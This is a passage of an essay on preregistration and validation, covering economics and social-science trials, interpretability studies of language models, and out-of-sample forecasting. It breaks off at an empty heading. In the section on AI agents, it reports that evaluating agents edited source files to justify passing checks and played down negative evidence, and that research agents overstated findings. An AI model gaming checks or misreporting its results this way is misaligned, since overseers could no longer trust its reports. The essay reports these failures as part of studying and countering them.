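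They first showed that medical-style registration leaves plenty of room for this. In simulations with no real effect, they fixed the treatment and the outcome in advance and left other choices open. With 200 observations, a researcher who could choose among ten arbitrary ways of splitting the sample in two had a 40% chance of finding a significant result. The freedom to choose where to divide a continuous outcome into high and low raised the chance to 62%. But switching between three common models for yes-or-no outcomes gave no useful latitude.

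The strictest remedy would be to write the paper twice before the data arrive, once for a positive and once for a negative result, and publish the version that matches the result. Humphreys and colleagues tried something close to this with an aid programme in eastern Congo. They took early outcome data, scrambled the record of which villages had taken part, and wrote a complete "mock report" on the meaningless results. Writing it forced them to make dozens of small decisions and let them agree with the aid organisations on what would count as success. But they couldn't prepare an interpretation for every possible outcome, because fifteen hypotheses that can each come out positive, negative or unclear give 3¹⁵ patterns, or over 14 million. They concluded that researchers can register how they will interpret a single test, but that any account of the whole pattern is theorising after the fact.

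They therefore proposed plans that are comprehensive but not binding. Researchers would register mock tables or working code with an independent registry. They could depart from the plan if they said so and, where possible, reported both analyses. The proposal exempts exploratory work and studies of already available data, including much historical research.

A plan that authors can abandon may seem useless, but Humphreys and colleagues use a simple model to show why it isn't. Suppose that a share q of hypotheses is true, and that the planned test comes out positive with probability p_T for a true hypothesis and p_F for a false one. Among positive results from authors who kept to their plans, the share that is false is

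(1 − q)p_F / (q·p_T + (1 − q)p_F),

exactly as it would be if plans were binding. Their illustrative values are q = 0.5, p_T = 0.8 and p_F = 0.05, which make it 6%. They also assume that someone who fishes after a negative result will find a positive one 50% of the time if the hypothesis is true and 40% of the time if it is false. On these numbers, 79% of the fished results are false.

If half of all researchers fish for positive results and the others never change their plans, 22% of all positive results are false. Readers need a registry to tell the results with a 6% error rate from those with a 79% error rate. In practice, some departures from a plan improve the analysis, so the second error rate would be lower than 79%.

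In *Fisheries Management*, a comment on the proposal, Laitin (2013) credits it with recognising how much scientific learning would be lost under a rigidly enforced regime. The benefit of a flexible regime depends on authors flagging their departures from the plan, or on somebody comparing the paper with the plan.

### How plans have worked in practice

Registries are partly a response to the "file drawer", the studies that are never published. *Publication Bias in the Social Sciences* (Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits, 2014) could measure this problem because it used a complete list of studies from one American programme, which runs survey experiments for researchers whose proposals have passed peer review. Among 221 studies, those with strong results were 40 percentage points more likely to be published than those with null results, and 60 points more likely to be written up at all. Most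 null results were therefore never submitted to an editor. A registry would at least show that such studies had begun, but in a survey by Ofosu and Posner, only 38% of researchers had ever looked in one for this purpose.

Ofosu and Posner also read 195 plans from 2011 to 2016, nearly all for experiments. Of these, 90% stated clear hypotheses and 77% clearly defined the main outcome. Only 68% specified the exact statistical model, 25% described how the researchers would handle missing data, and 8% mentioned outliers. Registering more than 50 hypotheses, as 8% of plans did, also left researchers leeway. Just over half of the plans met all four basic requirements: a clear hypothesis, a clear outcome, a clear treatment and an exact model.

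Ninety-three of these plans could be compared with a paper. In 61% of cases, the researchers reported every primary hypothesis. The median paper left out a quarter of its registered hypotheses, primary and secondary. In 18% of papers, the researchers tested hypotheses that were not in the plan, and most of these papers (82%) did not mention this. Space limits and reviewers' requests probably explain many of the omissions, as Ofosu and Posner grant, but the readers of Humphreys and colleagues' model need to know about departures, whatever their cause. Few people check for them, and only 39% of the surveyed researchers who had submitted preregistered work recalled a reviewer ever mentioning the plan.

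Brodeur and colleagues tested whether pre-analysis plans reduce p-hacking, the practice of adjusting an analysis until its result is significant. They collected 15,992 test statistics from 314 articles on randomised trials, published in 15 leading economics journals between 2018 and 2021. If researchers push results over the 5% significance threshold, there should be too many test statistics just above it and too few just below, so they compared the numbers in a narrow band on either side. They counted 83 articles as preregistered, 44 of them with a plan. Registration by itself made no detectable difference, but articles with a plan showed less sign of p-hacking and publication bias around the threshold.

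This fits the idea that detail is what matters, but the evidence is modest. It rests on 44 articles whose authors chose to write a plan, and those authors may be more careful in general. Brodeur and colleagues add that the association might disappear if journals made plans compulsory. The method also cannot detect p-hacking that moves a result far beyond the threshold.

A bare registration may still earn credit it doesn't deserve. Imai, Toussaert and colleagues (2025) surveyed 519 researchers for *Pre-Registration and Pre-Analysis Plans in Experimental Economics* and found that they give more credence to preregistered tests but disagree about how comprehensive a registration should be.

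The largest contrast comes from registered reports in psychology. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, looked at the first hypothesis in each of 152 ordinary articles and 71 registered reports. The results supported it in 96% of the ordinary articles, a rate that is hard to believe, and in 44% of the registered reports. The choice of topic may explain part of the gap, since more than half of the registered reports were replications, which researchers often undertake because they doubt the original result. But among the other registered reports, the figure was only 50%.

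Political scientists have had a more mixed experience. For a 2016 special issue, *Comparative Political Studies* asked for manuscripts without results, received 19 and published three. The guest editors found that reviewers paid more attention to theory and design but had trouble anticipating what a null result would mean. Ofosu and Posner report that authors generally liked the process, but the journal's editors decided that the drawbacks outweighed the benefits and did not adopt it for the whole journal. A similar experiment at the *Journal of Development Economics* went better, although its organisers also found that reviewers struggled to judge a paper without its findings.

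Pre-analysis plans take time to write. In Ofosu and Posner's survey, 88% of researchers typically spent at least a week on one, and 26% spent more than a month. Still, 64% thought the time was worth it, and about eight in ten said writing the plan led them to improve their study.

### Objections

At a psychology conference in 2018, Richard Shiffrin argued that researchers should not use preregistration generally, because science is post hoc and most progress comes from unexpected results. *Don't Interfere with my Art*, a reply on the statistics blog Bayesian Spectacles, argues that this conclusion does not follow. Researchers who preregister can still explore, but they may not use the same data both to notice that a model looks promising and to confirm that it is.

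This answers the objection that plans forbid discovery, but it doesn't address Shiffrin's view of where progress comes from. The bloggers concede that preregistration may be of little use early in building a model. They think it is useful later, when someone tests the model on new data. Few researchers seem to feel stifled. In Ofosu and Posner's survey, 11% said that a plan restricted their exploration "quite a bit", and 43% said not at all.

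It is harder to rule out that researchers secretly looked at the data before writing their plan. A time stamp shows when they deposited the plan but not what they had already seen. Ofosu and Posner found that 19% of the plans they read dated from after data collection, and readers must trust that those researchers had not yet opened the files. Brodeur and colleagues ask readers to treat their own study of preregistration as exploratory, because they cannot prove that they posted their plan before running any analysis.

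Preregistration protects best when researchers register before the data exist or while somebody else controls them. David Neumark specified how he would analyse the American minimum-wage increases of 1996 and 1997 before the data became available, in what Casey and colleagues believe was the first pre-analysis plan in economics. Where the data already exist, a colleague can shuffle the key variable and let the analyst choose a model on the shuffled version, as with the scrambled records in Congo. In interpretability research, anyone with a network's parameters can produce new data privately in minutes, so a registration date gives less assurance that the plan came before the data.

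Maziarz (2026), in *Will preregistration solve the replication crisis?*, argues that even perfect preregistered plans would not change researchers' incentives. Journals reward novelty, and results depend on small choices of design and analysis. Researchers can therefore openly register whichever defensible design is most likely to contradict the existing literature, which Maziarz calls "pre-hacking". For instance, a researcher who wants a drug to look effective can plan to compare it with a sugar pill instead of a placebo that imitates its side effects. Conflicting results then accumulate in the field even though each team follows its plan.

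Maziarz is right that preregistration constrains single studies and not whole fields. It is unclear how much pre-hacking occurs, because it works only if researchers can guess which design will give the result they want. Sometimes they can, as in the sugar pill example, but Breznau and colleagues could explain very little of the variation in results among their 73 teams even after recording every team's choices, which suggests that guessing is often difficult. Registered reports also weaken the incentive to pre-hack, since the journal commits to publishing before anyone knows the result, although it may still prefer plans that seem likely to produce something new.

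### What a registered plan certifies

A plan with a reliable date shows that researchers had made a particular prediction and chosen how to test it by that date. If they also had no access to the relevant data, the data cannot have shaped the prediction, so the result has what Worrall calls use novelty. If they then ran the planned tests and reported all of them, the p-values can keep their ordinary meaning.

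None of this shows that the explanation behind the prediction is true, because a rival explanation may predict the same result. The same holds for explanations of a null result. Casey and colleagues think that GoBifo failed to change village institutions mainly because local elites kept control of the new committees. They have some evidence for this, since traditional authorities and elders chaired about half of the committees in both programme and control villages. But their preregistered tests support only the finding that institutions did not change, and not their explanation for it.

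Preregistration also doesn't fix a bad test. Humphreys and colleagues imagine a researcher who plans to measure twenty outcomes and to call a treatment effective if any one of them is significant at the 5% level. Following this plan exactly would not reduce the high risk of a false positive from running twenty tests.

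## Preregistered studies of model internals

Machine-learning researchers have long guarded against fitting an answer to the data by dividing the data into three sets. They build a model on training data, choose between versions on validation data, and measure the chosen version once on test data they have set aside. Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2023), in *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling*, argued that this still leaves researchers too much freedom and proposed adding preregistration.

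One of their examples is predicting how far posts spread on social media. A researcher can report close to 100% accuracy at predicting whether a post will get at least ten reposts, because few posts get that many. But the same data and model explain only about 35% of the variance in the number of reposts. A researcher who tries both before the test can publish the more impressive version without misusing the test data.

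Hofman and colleagues wrote a two-part preregistration form. Before training, researchers record the question, the outcome, the data, the measure of success and the simpler methods they will compare against. Before testing, they record the finished model, any changes to the first part, and whether they have already seen the test data. Six doctoral students tried the form while predicting depression in teenagers from a survey. When interviewers asked what they would do if test accuracy were disappointing, three described going back to the test data, which the form was meant to discourage.

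Besides a measure of accuracy, researchers who preregister an explanation of a model's internals need to name the components they expect to matter, the intervention they will use to test this, and the result that would count against the explanation.

### Sign errors in five language models

Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026), in *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, preregistered a study of one kind of mathematical mistake. In one case, Qwen-2.5-72B calculated the determinant of a 4×4 matrix as 323 instead of 83. It did all the multiplication and addition correctly but wrote a minus where the method requires a plus. The researchers wanted to know which layers write the wrong sign, and whether intervening on those layers would change the sign. Interpretability researchers often treat a successful intervention as proof that they found the right place, and assume that they can intervene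 once they have found it.

The researchers studied five open models on two tasks, determinants and integration by parts (a calculus method that introduces a new minus sign each time it is applied). They collected sign errors and correct solutions in two batches. They used the discovery batch of 1,000 cases to choose the layers, the direction of the intervention and the pass criteria. The held-out batch contained 2,253 cases from new problems. They allowed themselves to restart a held-out run if it crashed, but not because they disliked its result.

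For each case, they replayed the model's own solution up to the token before the sign. They then applied the model's final output step to the activations after every layer, as if the model had to answer from there. At each layer, they recorded the lead, which is the logit of the sign the model wrote minus the logit of the other sign, and calculated how much that layer's MLP added to it.

The intervention uses a "sign direction". Agarwal and colleagues took the vector with which the model scores a minus, subtracted the vector for a plus, adjusted the scale and shortened the result to a unit vector d̂. They then replaced an MLP's output h with

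h − α(h·d̂)d̂.

At α = 1, this removes the MLP's entire contribution along the sign direction. At α = 3, the highest value in the main experiment, it reverses the contribution and doubles its size.

Between 31 August and 15 September 2026, they froze a plan for each model in git, a program that stores successive versions of files. Each plan contained six predictions with numerical pass criteria:

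1. The model settles on the wrong sign in its late layers.
2. The chosen layers push towards the sign that the model writes.
3. The sign direction separates cases with a minus from cases with a plus.
4. Removing the layers' contribution, or the sign direction within it, weakens the wrong sign.
5. Related interventions affect correct answers in a stated way.
6. Subtracting the sign direction changes the written sign, while a random direction of the same size does not.

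The researchers predicted that the interventions would change almost nothing in Phi-4. They withdrew one criterion for Gemma on the day they registered it, before measuring anything. The models passed 23 of the remaining 29 checks.

| Model | Determinant errors that peak in the last quarter of the layers | Held-out minus signs changed, determinants | Held-out minus signs changed, integration | Checks passed |
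|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 72% | 17 of 41 | 15 of 28 | 1 of 5 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 95% | 39 of 114 | 39 of 56 | 5 of 6 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 97% | 5 of 122 | 3 of 68 | 6 of 6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 94% | 42 of 121 | 13 of 14 | 6 of 6 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 80% | 6 of 25 | 10 of 25 | 5 of 6 |

Phi-4 had the clearest localisation but was the hardest to change, so a researcher can know where a model makes a decision without knowing whether an intervention there will work. The effects in the other models are specific to the sign direction, since a random direction of the same size changed only 1 of 923 signs across both batches.

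Agarwal and colleagues report in their abstract that 13 of 14 cases succeeded in Llama, the most favourable result in the table. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 66% to nearly 100%. This result is not among the 29 checks, because they registered Llama's integration problems in a separate document, where 11 of 12 checks passed. On determinants the figure was 42 of 121, and nine of those changes turned a correct sign into a wrong one. They added the determinant experiment after freezing the plan and labelled it exploratory, but they still count it among the 23 passes. Without it, 22 of 28 checks passed.

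The same intervention makes Llama less likely to write a minus sign whether or not a minus is correct, so it does not specifically repair mistakes. On determinants, it turned 131 of Llama's 138 correct minus signs into plus signs and left all 72 correct plus signs unchanged.

All six checks passed for Phi-4, which shows that it also resists on new problems. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers chose their criteria from the discovery batch and so probably already knew that Phi-4 resists. Nobody had predicted the result from a theory of which models resist.

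The paper offers two post hoc explanations. One distinguishes "stamps", layers that always push towards a minus sign, from "amplifiers", layers that strengthen whichever sign the model already favours. The paper suggests that the intervention works more readily on stamps than on amplifiers. Its own results count against this, because it classifies Llama as a pure amplifier, yet 13 of Llama's 14 signs changed.

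The other explanation is that Phi-4's preference for the wrong sign is too strong for the intervention to reverse. On determinants, the wrong sign led by a median of 17.8 logits in the discovery batch, compared with roughly 5.5 to 7.5 in Gemma, Llama and Qwen. The intervention cut the lead by a little under half, which is rarely enough to reverse it. About fifteen layers contributed to the lead, and the two that the researchers targeted supplied only 19% of the MLPs' contribution towards the written sign. This explanation fits better, though not perfectly. Qwen's median lead on integration was 17.3 logits in a discovery batch of ten errors, yet the intervention changed 10 of its 25 held-out signs. Agarwal and colleagues label their analysis of Phi-4 exploratory. They could test this explanation by measuring the lead in a sixth model and registering a prediction of how many signs the intervention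 will change.

### What the misses taught

Only one of the six failures was an outright miss. Agarwal and colleagues predicted that the sign direction would separate Qwen's minus and plus cases at layers 75 and 78. The order was reversed at those layers, and the predicted separation appeared only at layer 79. Without a frozen plan, they could have reported the separation at layer 79 without readers knowing that they had expected it earlier.

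Four of the five near-misses were in Gemma. The researchers attribute them to having frozen the cut-offs at layers 55 and 58, when the held-out data supported 58 and 60. That cannot explain all four, because one criterion required at least half of the errors to peak at layer 55 or later, and only 43% did on determinants and 40% on integration. A deeper cut-off would have made these figures lower. Gemma's signs are determined late less consistently than the researchers had expected.

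This miss also shows how much a percentage depends on its definition. The 72% for Gemma in the table counts every peak in the last quarter of the layers and leaves out errors in which the wrong sign ended with a lead of less than 2 logits. Qwen's figure is 80% by the same definition but 61% by the registered one, barely above the 60% pass mark. The researchers disclose the difference, and because they had registered a definition, they had to publish the lower number as well.

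The paper is unclear about which of Gemma's layers were frozen. The appendix with the scores lists layers 55 and 58, and says the main text was free to use a better pair identified from the held-out data. The main text, however, lists 58 and 60 as the frozen layers. Gemma passed only the check on changing signs, with 18 changes, and the results for layers 58 and 60 also add up to 18. Gemma may therefore have passed using layers that were not in the plan. A reader would have to open the repository to find out.

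### A study of merged models and a study of Mamba-2

Zhu (2026), in *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference*, registered a study of model merging. Researchers can fine-tune one copy of a model on each of two tasks and then add both sets of parameter changes to the original. Sometimes the merged model has both skills, and sometimes its performance collapses. Many researchers diagnose a bad merge by measuring interference between the two changes inside the model. Zhu's measure at a given layer is

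I = h_AB − h_A − h_B + h_0,

where h_AB is the merged model's activation, h_A and h_B are the activations with only one change each, and h_0 is the original model's activation. If the changes simply added up, I would be zero. Zhu removed I entirely from merged models that had collapsed, and their performance did not recover. The interference accompanies the collapse without causing it.

Zhu preregistered 14 predictions for the original study. Seven held, four failed and three were partly right. One of the failed predictions was that putting a prompt into an instruction template would reduce the interference that layers generate. The template increased it in all three training seeds. Zhu also recorded a confidence for each prediction. Ten of these were numerical and averaged 60%, and of those ten predictions, five held and one was partly right. Ten predictions are too few to judge calibration,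 but the confidences show that Zhu did not register only predictions that seemed safe.

Zhu revised the plan after seeing the first results and registered six of the 14 predictions in that revision. Four of the six held. The six still count as predictions because Zhu made them before running the experiments that tested them, but the earlier results informed them. The removal experiments on collapsed merges came later, under follow-up registrations that bring the total to 81 predictions.

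Zhu had also fixed in advance how to interpret a check on numerical precision, which showed that 75–90% of the interference that layers seemed to generate was rounding error. Zhu had estimated a 55% chance that the signal was real. The registered check revealed the fault in the measure, which a registered prediction alone would not have done.

In *A Circuit, Not The Circuit*, Jiang and Zhang (2026) studied Mamba and Mamba-2, language models that keep a running summary of the text instead of attending to every earlier word. A gate determines how strongly each token overwrites the summary, and it opens unusually wide at the start of a text and at line breaks. In Mamba-2, each head has one gate. Jiang and Zhang selected the heads whose gates respond specifically to the start of a text and asked whether these heads are the circuit that handles it.

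The study registered a large grid of interventions and several predictions about measurement. One prediction was that at least three of four other measures would pick out much the same units, with an overlap above 0.4 on a scale where 1 means identical sets. The overlap was between 0.07 and 0.15, not far above the 0.05 expected by chance. Another prediction, that two of the measures would be negatively correlated, was clearly true in only two of seven models. The prediction that gate values would form two clusters held easily.

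Jiang and Zhang gathered the evidence for the title later, during revision. They selected heads in the largest Mamba-2 model by a different rule and got a set of 254 that shared only 13 with the original set. Disabling either set damaged the model's predictions by a similar amount. They then disabled only the unshared heads in each set. In all four combinations of two model sizes and two kinds of prediction, disabling the unshared heads from at least one set still had a clear effect. They also added the experiment in which changing the gates' input did almost nothing, while silencing the same heads did great damage.

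An appendix identifies these analyses as additions, but the introduction describes the evidence as a preregistered grid, so a reader who stops there will trust the main claim too much. The test that excludes the shared heads is still good evidence, since it could easily have shown that those heads account for the whole effect. Readers cannot know how many other controls the researchers tried.

### What a date proves about an open model

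Preregistration loses force in this field if researchers can privately test an open model before they write the plan. The plan's date matters as evidence that they didn't yet know the results, so its value depends on how hard the results were to get early. For GoBifo, the date was good evidence because nobody could have obtained the follow-up data sooner. Jiang and Zhang's interventions, however, took about 170 hours of computing, nearly all of it on a single gaming graphics card. Someone could run the whole study in about a week, write a plan to match and then announce the results. In the sign-error study, the researchers stored the held-out cases with each plan, so they had everything they needed to run the tests first.

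They say they did not, and their results make this plausible, since anyone who had looked would have set criteria that Gemma could pass. Zhu's failed predictions are reassuring in the same way. But this evidence is weak, because a careful cheat would include some failures. It also gives readers more reason to trust researchers whose predictions failed than those whose predictions succeeded. A plan still helps an honest researcher, because it prevents them from misremembering what they expected.

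One way to make a preregistration's date meaningful is to make predictions about networks that nobody has trained yet. Zhu froze four predictions for Llama-3.2-1B before training any of the fine-tuned versions that would test them. But a researcher who controls the training can do it in secret first, and the same seed and data will give nearly the same network, so somebody else should draw the seed after the plan is public. Training other seeds beforehand would be legitimate, just as it is legitimate to study past elections before predicting the next one. The prediction would still be a demanding test, because circuits can differ between training runs of the same model, as He and colleagues found. This approach suits small models and cheap fine-tuning, but it does not help with a claim about one particular large model that is already in use.

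Outsiders can instead make predictions about a model before its developer releases it, much as David Neumark did with minimum-wage data that were not yet available. The developer's own staff could not prove in this way that they hadn't already seen the results. The prediction must also carry over to a new model, so it would have to specify, for example, "in the last quarter of the layers" rather than "at layer 79". Agarwal and colleagues studied their five models in sequence and used what they learned to improve the criteria for later ones. They could have used the first four to predict whether the fifth would resist, before running anything on it.

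A third party could also keep the test data. Hofman and colleagues describe competitions in which an organiser publishes the training data and keeps the test answers secret. If the model is open, participants can work out the answers themselves, so the organiser would have to hide the prompts too. Hiding the prompts gives limited protection if participants can write similar ones. The determinant problems, for example, came from a public generator, so anyone could have made thousands more and learned how each model behaves on them. An organiser could prevent this by also keeping the model private and running the interventions that participants submit. Participants would then need a similar model to explore, and their explanation might not transfer to the private one.

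Public version histories are the easiest option. Hofman and colleagues suggested storing dated forms in a code repository, and Zhu's study and the sign-error study both used a similar method. A history shows changes that a finished article can leave out, such as the criterion withdrawn for Gemma. But git takes its dates from the author's computer, and the author can set them to anything, so readers need a copy that reached someone else's server by the claimed date. Even then, the history contains only what the author chose to store, so it won't show private trial runs.

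The objection to dated plans therefore holds for open models that already exist, because a plan's date cannot show that researchers did not already know the answer. The plan still commits them to one analysis, which is valuable when circuits vary with the method as much as Mahale found. New training runs with independently drawn seeds can show that researchers did not know the answer in advance, and so can predictions by outsiders about unreleased models.

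### Checking the plan against the code

Easy access to a model makes a preregistration date weaker evidence, but it also makes the work easier to check afterwards, because anyone with the code, the data and the model can rerun it. Reviewers rarely have time to do this. Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues built a set of AI agents to do these checks (*The Story is Not the Science*, 2026).

MechEvalAgent, a system built by Bai and colleagues, takes a research plan, report, code and data as input. It uses a checklist to assess whether the conclusions follow from the results, whether the code runs and reproduces the same numbers, and whether the findings extend to new models or data. Bai and colleagues tested it on 30 pieces of interpretability research. AI agents produced 20 of these, half by replicating known studies and half by pursuing open questions. The other ten were repositories written by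 people. Three co-authors judged the same work with the same checklist, one person per piece.

The human judges found 87 failures. The agents caught 67 of these and reported 51 more. At least one reproducibility check failed in 93% of the projects, and at least one coherence check failed in 80%. Many of the failures were mundane, such as missing packages or a notebook that would not open. Others affected the findings. One human-written repository contained no code for two experiments reported in the paper. In another project, an AI agent had calculated a correlation on only the first 20 examples without saying so. It reported 0.66, but the correlation on the full dataset was 0.72.

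Running the code improved agreement with the human judges. The full system agreed with them on more than 80% of checklist items, while versions that could read only the report, or could read the code but not run it, averaged about 45%. The full system was also faster than people, who needed 2.2 hours on average. It took under half an hour for most agent-written projects and about an hour for human-written ones.

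The count of 51 additional failures is probably too high. Bai and colleagues ran the system three times on each project and recorded a failure if any run reported one, which finds more real problems but also produces more false alarms. Some disagreements were about what the checklist meant, such as whether repeated blocks of code count as redundant. The judges who gave the system's assessments high marks had also built the system.

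The checklist item most relevant to preregistration is whether the code does what the plan describes, and 23% of projects failed it. For the human-written work, Bai and colleagues had to reconstruct the plan from the finished paper, so the figure is weak evidence of how often people depart from plans they wrote in advance. But the same check would work on a registered plan. Agarwal and colleagues published a program that recalculates 17 of their main numbers from the stored results. A program that compared the layers in each frozen plan with the layers in each run could answer the question about Gemma in seconds.

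Rerunning code cannot resolve every dispute. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two peer-reviewed papers that reached contradictory conclusions about how a network produces the same behaviour. Each paper's code might have run perfectly, but a third paper later showed that differences in method had made their results impossible to compare, and that both were partly right.

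Lan and colleagues call for continuous review on a shared platform, where researchers could post replications, failed replications, criticisms and partial results at any time after publication. Much of this material now disappears into chat servers and social media. The community would turn recurring lessons into guidelines that anyone could challenge. The platform would also record which evidence and assumptions each claim depends on, so readers could see which other claims are in doubt if a result is overturned. This would address Maziarz's complaint that contradictory results pile up even when every team follows its plan. The platform is still only a proposal, and Lan and colleagues acknowledge that it needs active participants to be useful. Researchers get little credit for checking other people's work, which the platform would not change by itself.

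### When AI agents write the explanations

Checking is more urgent when AI agents do interpretability research, because they produce a lot of it and tend to overstate their results. Bai and colleagues had one agent replicate the work on the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2. The agent concluded that the evidence strongly supported the hypothesis, but the circuit it had found retained −4.2% of the model's logit difference, so it slightly favoured the wrong name. Another agent claimed to have found an important circuit for recognising unanswerable questions, although removing the circuit had only 0.73 times the effect of removing random components.

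Bai and colleagues suspect that the agent given the indirect-object task reproduced the published conclusion from its training data. If so, replicating famous studies is a poor test, because an agent can write the right explanation without finding any evidence for it. Open questions avoid this problem, but they have no established answer for the judge to compare with the agent's. The judge can still check whether the agent's conclusion follows from its own numbers, and in both of these cases it did not.

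The evaluating agents need supervision too. In early runs, they sometimes edited the source files to justify a pass, although their instructions forbade it, or played down negative evidence when the instructions were ambiguous. They also occasionally altered code they had been told to copy exactly and rerun. Bai and colleagues responded by restricting access to the files, tracking every change and having a separate agent verify the replications. They also hid the original report from the replicating agent so it could not copy the expected numbers. These measures greatly reduced the problems but did not eliminate them. People also remained better at some things. One human judge noticed that an agent had presented a neuron's effect on a single translation task as its average over all tasks.

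An agent can run hundreds of experiments overnight and then write a plan that predicts the best result, so the date on its plan is even weaker evidence than the date on a person's that the plan came first. But software can record everything an agent does, which is impossible with a human researcher. Bai and colleagues already ask for the agent's prompts and plan along with its report. With a complete log, readers could check whether the agent had accessed the test cases before it wrote its predictions, as long as its operator published the logs of every session, not just the successful one.

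## Predicting interventions held out of the fit in the social sciences

A dated plan shows that researchers made a prediction before they saw the results, but some predictions are much harder to get right than others. Suppose a researcher builds a model of how people travel to work from a survey of a city's commuters. The easiest test is whether the model fits the ​choices of the commuters whose answers set its parameters. It is harder to predict the choices of other commuters in the same city, who have the same roads and buses. It is harder still to predict what commuters will do after a change that the data do not contain, such as a new railway line. Such a change is called a held-out intervention because it played no part in building the model.

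Todd and Wolpin (2003) point out in *Using a Social Experiment to Validate a Dynamic Behavioral Model* that good fit is weak evidence because researchers often revise a model until it fits. Predicting new cases exposes overfitting, but it won't show that a model depends on a pattern specific to present conditions.

### A pattern that fails when a government uses it

By the early 1970s, the main forecasting models of the economy implied that a government could permanently lower unemployment by accepting higher inflation. The American economist Robert Lucas argued in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) that these models could forecast the next few quarters well and still be useless for comparing policies, because people's decisions depend on their expectations and a new policy changes those expectations. This argument is now known as the Lucas critique.

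In one of Lucas's examples, firms sell in many separate markets. Each firm sees its own price at once but not the general price level. When its price rises, demand for its product may have grown, which is a reason to produce more, or all prices may have risen, which is not. The firm assumes that it is partly one and partly the other, and produces somewhat more. Across the economy, this gives

output above trend = θβ × (actual inflation − expected inflation).

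Here β is how strongly firms respond to a rise in their own price relative to other prices, and θ is the share of an unexpected price rise that they attribute to their own market. θ equals τ²/(σ² + τ²), where τ² is the variance of prices between markets and σ² is the variance of the general price level around what firms expected.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that β = 1 and σ² = τ², so θβ = 0.5. For twenty years inflation varies around 2%, and firms expect 2%. The data fall exactly on the line output above trend = 0.5 × inflation − 1. With 4% inflation, output is 1% above trend, and with no inflation it is 1% below. A line fitted to the first ten years predicts the next ten without error.

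The government then decides to hold inflation at 6%. The line implies that output will stay 2% above trend forever. Output is 2% above trend in the first year, because firms still expect 2% inflation and 0.5 × (6 − 2) = 2. Once firms expect 6%, output returns to trend, because 0.5 × (6 − 6) = 0, but inflation remains at 6%. The slope can also change. If policy makes inflation so erratic that σ² becomes three times τ², θ falls from a half to a quarter, because firms learn that a higher price usually means that all prices have risen.

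Lucas also estimated how large such errors could be. Economists had calculated the effect of an investment tax credit as if firms believed it was permanent. But firms that expect a credit to end soon hurry to invest while it lasts. For a credit that is typically absent for five years and then available for one, Lucas calculated an effect about 4.5 times as large as the standard method gave. The exact figure depends on his simplifying assumption that firms adjust fully within a year.

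The Lucas critique shows that a fitted relationship can shift, but not how much it will shift in a particular case. Keynesian economists later tested whether such shifts explained why inflation and unemployment rose together in the 1970s, and generally concluded that the main causes were different. Lucas still thought that economists could forecast the effects of a new policy if they modelled how people form expectations and if the government followed a rule that people understood. A network with fixed parameters doesn't revise its expectations during an experiment, so this particular reason for failure doesn't apply to it.

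### A forecast for a railway that had not opened

In the early 1970s, San Francisco was building BART, an electric rail system. Planners usually forecast traffic with "gravity models", which assume that more people travel between two zones if the zones are large and close together. The economist Daniel McFadden (2002), in *The Path to Discrete-Choice Models*, recalls that these models could say little about an entirely new form of transport. He modelled individual travellers instead. In his approach, the probability that a person chooses option i is

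P(i) = exp(V_i) / Σ_j exp(V_j),

where V_i adds up the option's fare, travel time, waiting time and so on, each weighted by how much it seems to matter in the choices people already make. A researcher can then add a railway that doesn't exist yet by entering its expected fares and times.

McFadden's team surveyed commuters in 1972 and a larger sample in 1973. They interviewed the same people in 1975, when BART was running.

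| Journeys to work | Predicted share | Actual share | Error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 6.3% | 6.2% | +0.1 |
| Bus | 14.9% | 12.2% | +2.7 |
| Carpool | 22.9% | 21.7% | +1.2 |
| Driving alone | 55.8% | 59.9% | −4.1 |

The official forecast was that BART would carry about 15% of work trips. BART also expected 258,500 riders in 1975, according to ACCESS Magazine (2016), but got 131,400.

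This was a demanding test, since nobody could have known the answer in advance and the official forecasters got it badly wrong. But McFadden says his team was partly "right for the wrong reasons". They overestimated how far people would walk to a station, so they underrated the importance of reaching BART by car or bus. They also predicted over a fifth more bus travel than there was. The other rows show that the model was good but had some offsetting errors, which might not offset each other in the next city. Someone who saw only the BART figures would miss these errors and think the model almost perfect.

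### Hiding the answer of an experiment

Another way to test a method is to hide the result of an experiment and see whether the method can recover it. LaLonde (1986), in *Evaluating the Econometric Evaluations of Training Programs with Experimental Data*, did this with an American programme of the mid-1970s that guaranteed 9 to 18 months of work to people with poor job prospects, including women on welfare, former drug addicts, former offenders and people who had not finished high school. The programme assigned qualified applicants at random to a job or to a control group, so comparing the two groups gives a trustworthy estimate of its effect. It raised women's annual earnings by $851 and men's by $886, in 1982 dollars.

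LaLonde then set the control group aside and estimated the effect as economists do when there is no experiment, by comparing the participants with people from two national data sources and adjusting for the differences between them. A raw comparison with male heads of household gave an estimate of about −$15,600, because these men had earned far more to begin with. Adjusting for age, schooling and race changed the estimate to −$8,067. When he controlled for all the recorded variables, including earlier earnings, the estimates for men ranged from −$1,228 to $1,466, depending on the comparison group.

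Economists tried to weed out bad estimates by checking whether the two groups had similar earnings before the programme, as comparable groups should. One comparison group, women on welfare who were not working when surveyed in 1976, passed easily, with earnings within about $100 of the participants'. Yet using this group produced an estimate about $2,100 above the experimental one, or roughly 3.5 times as large. LaLonde could not see how a researcher without the experiment would have known which estimate to believe.

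Forty years of better methods have only partly solved the problem. Imbens and Xu (2025), in *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods*, applied modern methods to a subset of LaLonde's data that includes 185 trained men. The experimental estimate for this subset is $1,794, and several methods came close to it with one of the two comparison groups. They then used the same methods to estimate the programme's effect on earnings in 1975, before these men had entered it. The true effect must be zero, but every method gave a large negative estimate.

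The check may have failed because it has to leave 1975 earnings out of the adjustment, and they could be an essential control. Or the two groups may differ in ways that nobody recorded, in which case the methods came close to $1,794 partly by luck. Luck is a real possibility, because most of the modern estimates on LaLonde's original sample of men are negative.

An estimate of the average effect can also be accurate when the estimates for subgroups are not. Imbens and Xu estimated separate effects for men with different backgrounds. These ranged from −$236 to $3,817 in the experiment and from −$5,667 to $7,102 with the outside comparison group, although the average from the outside group was about right. The two sets of estimates agreed better after they dropped people who had no close counterpart in the other group.

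### A subsidy that no family in the data had received

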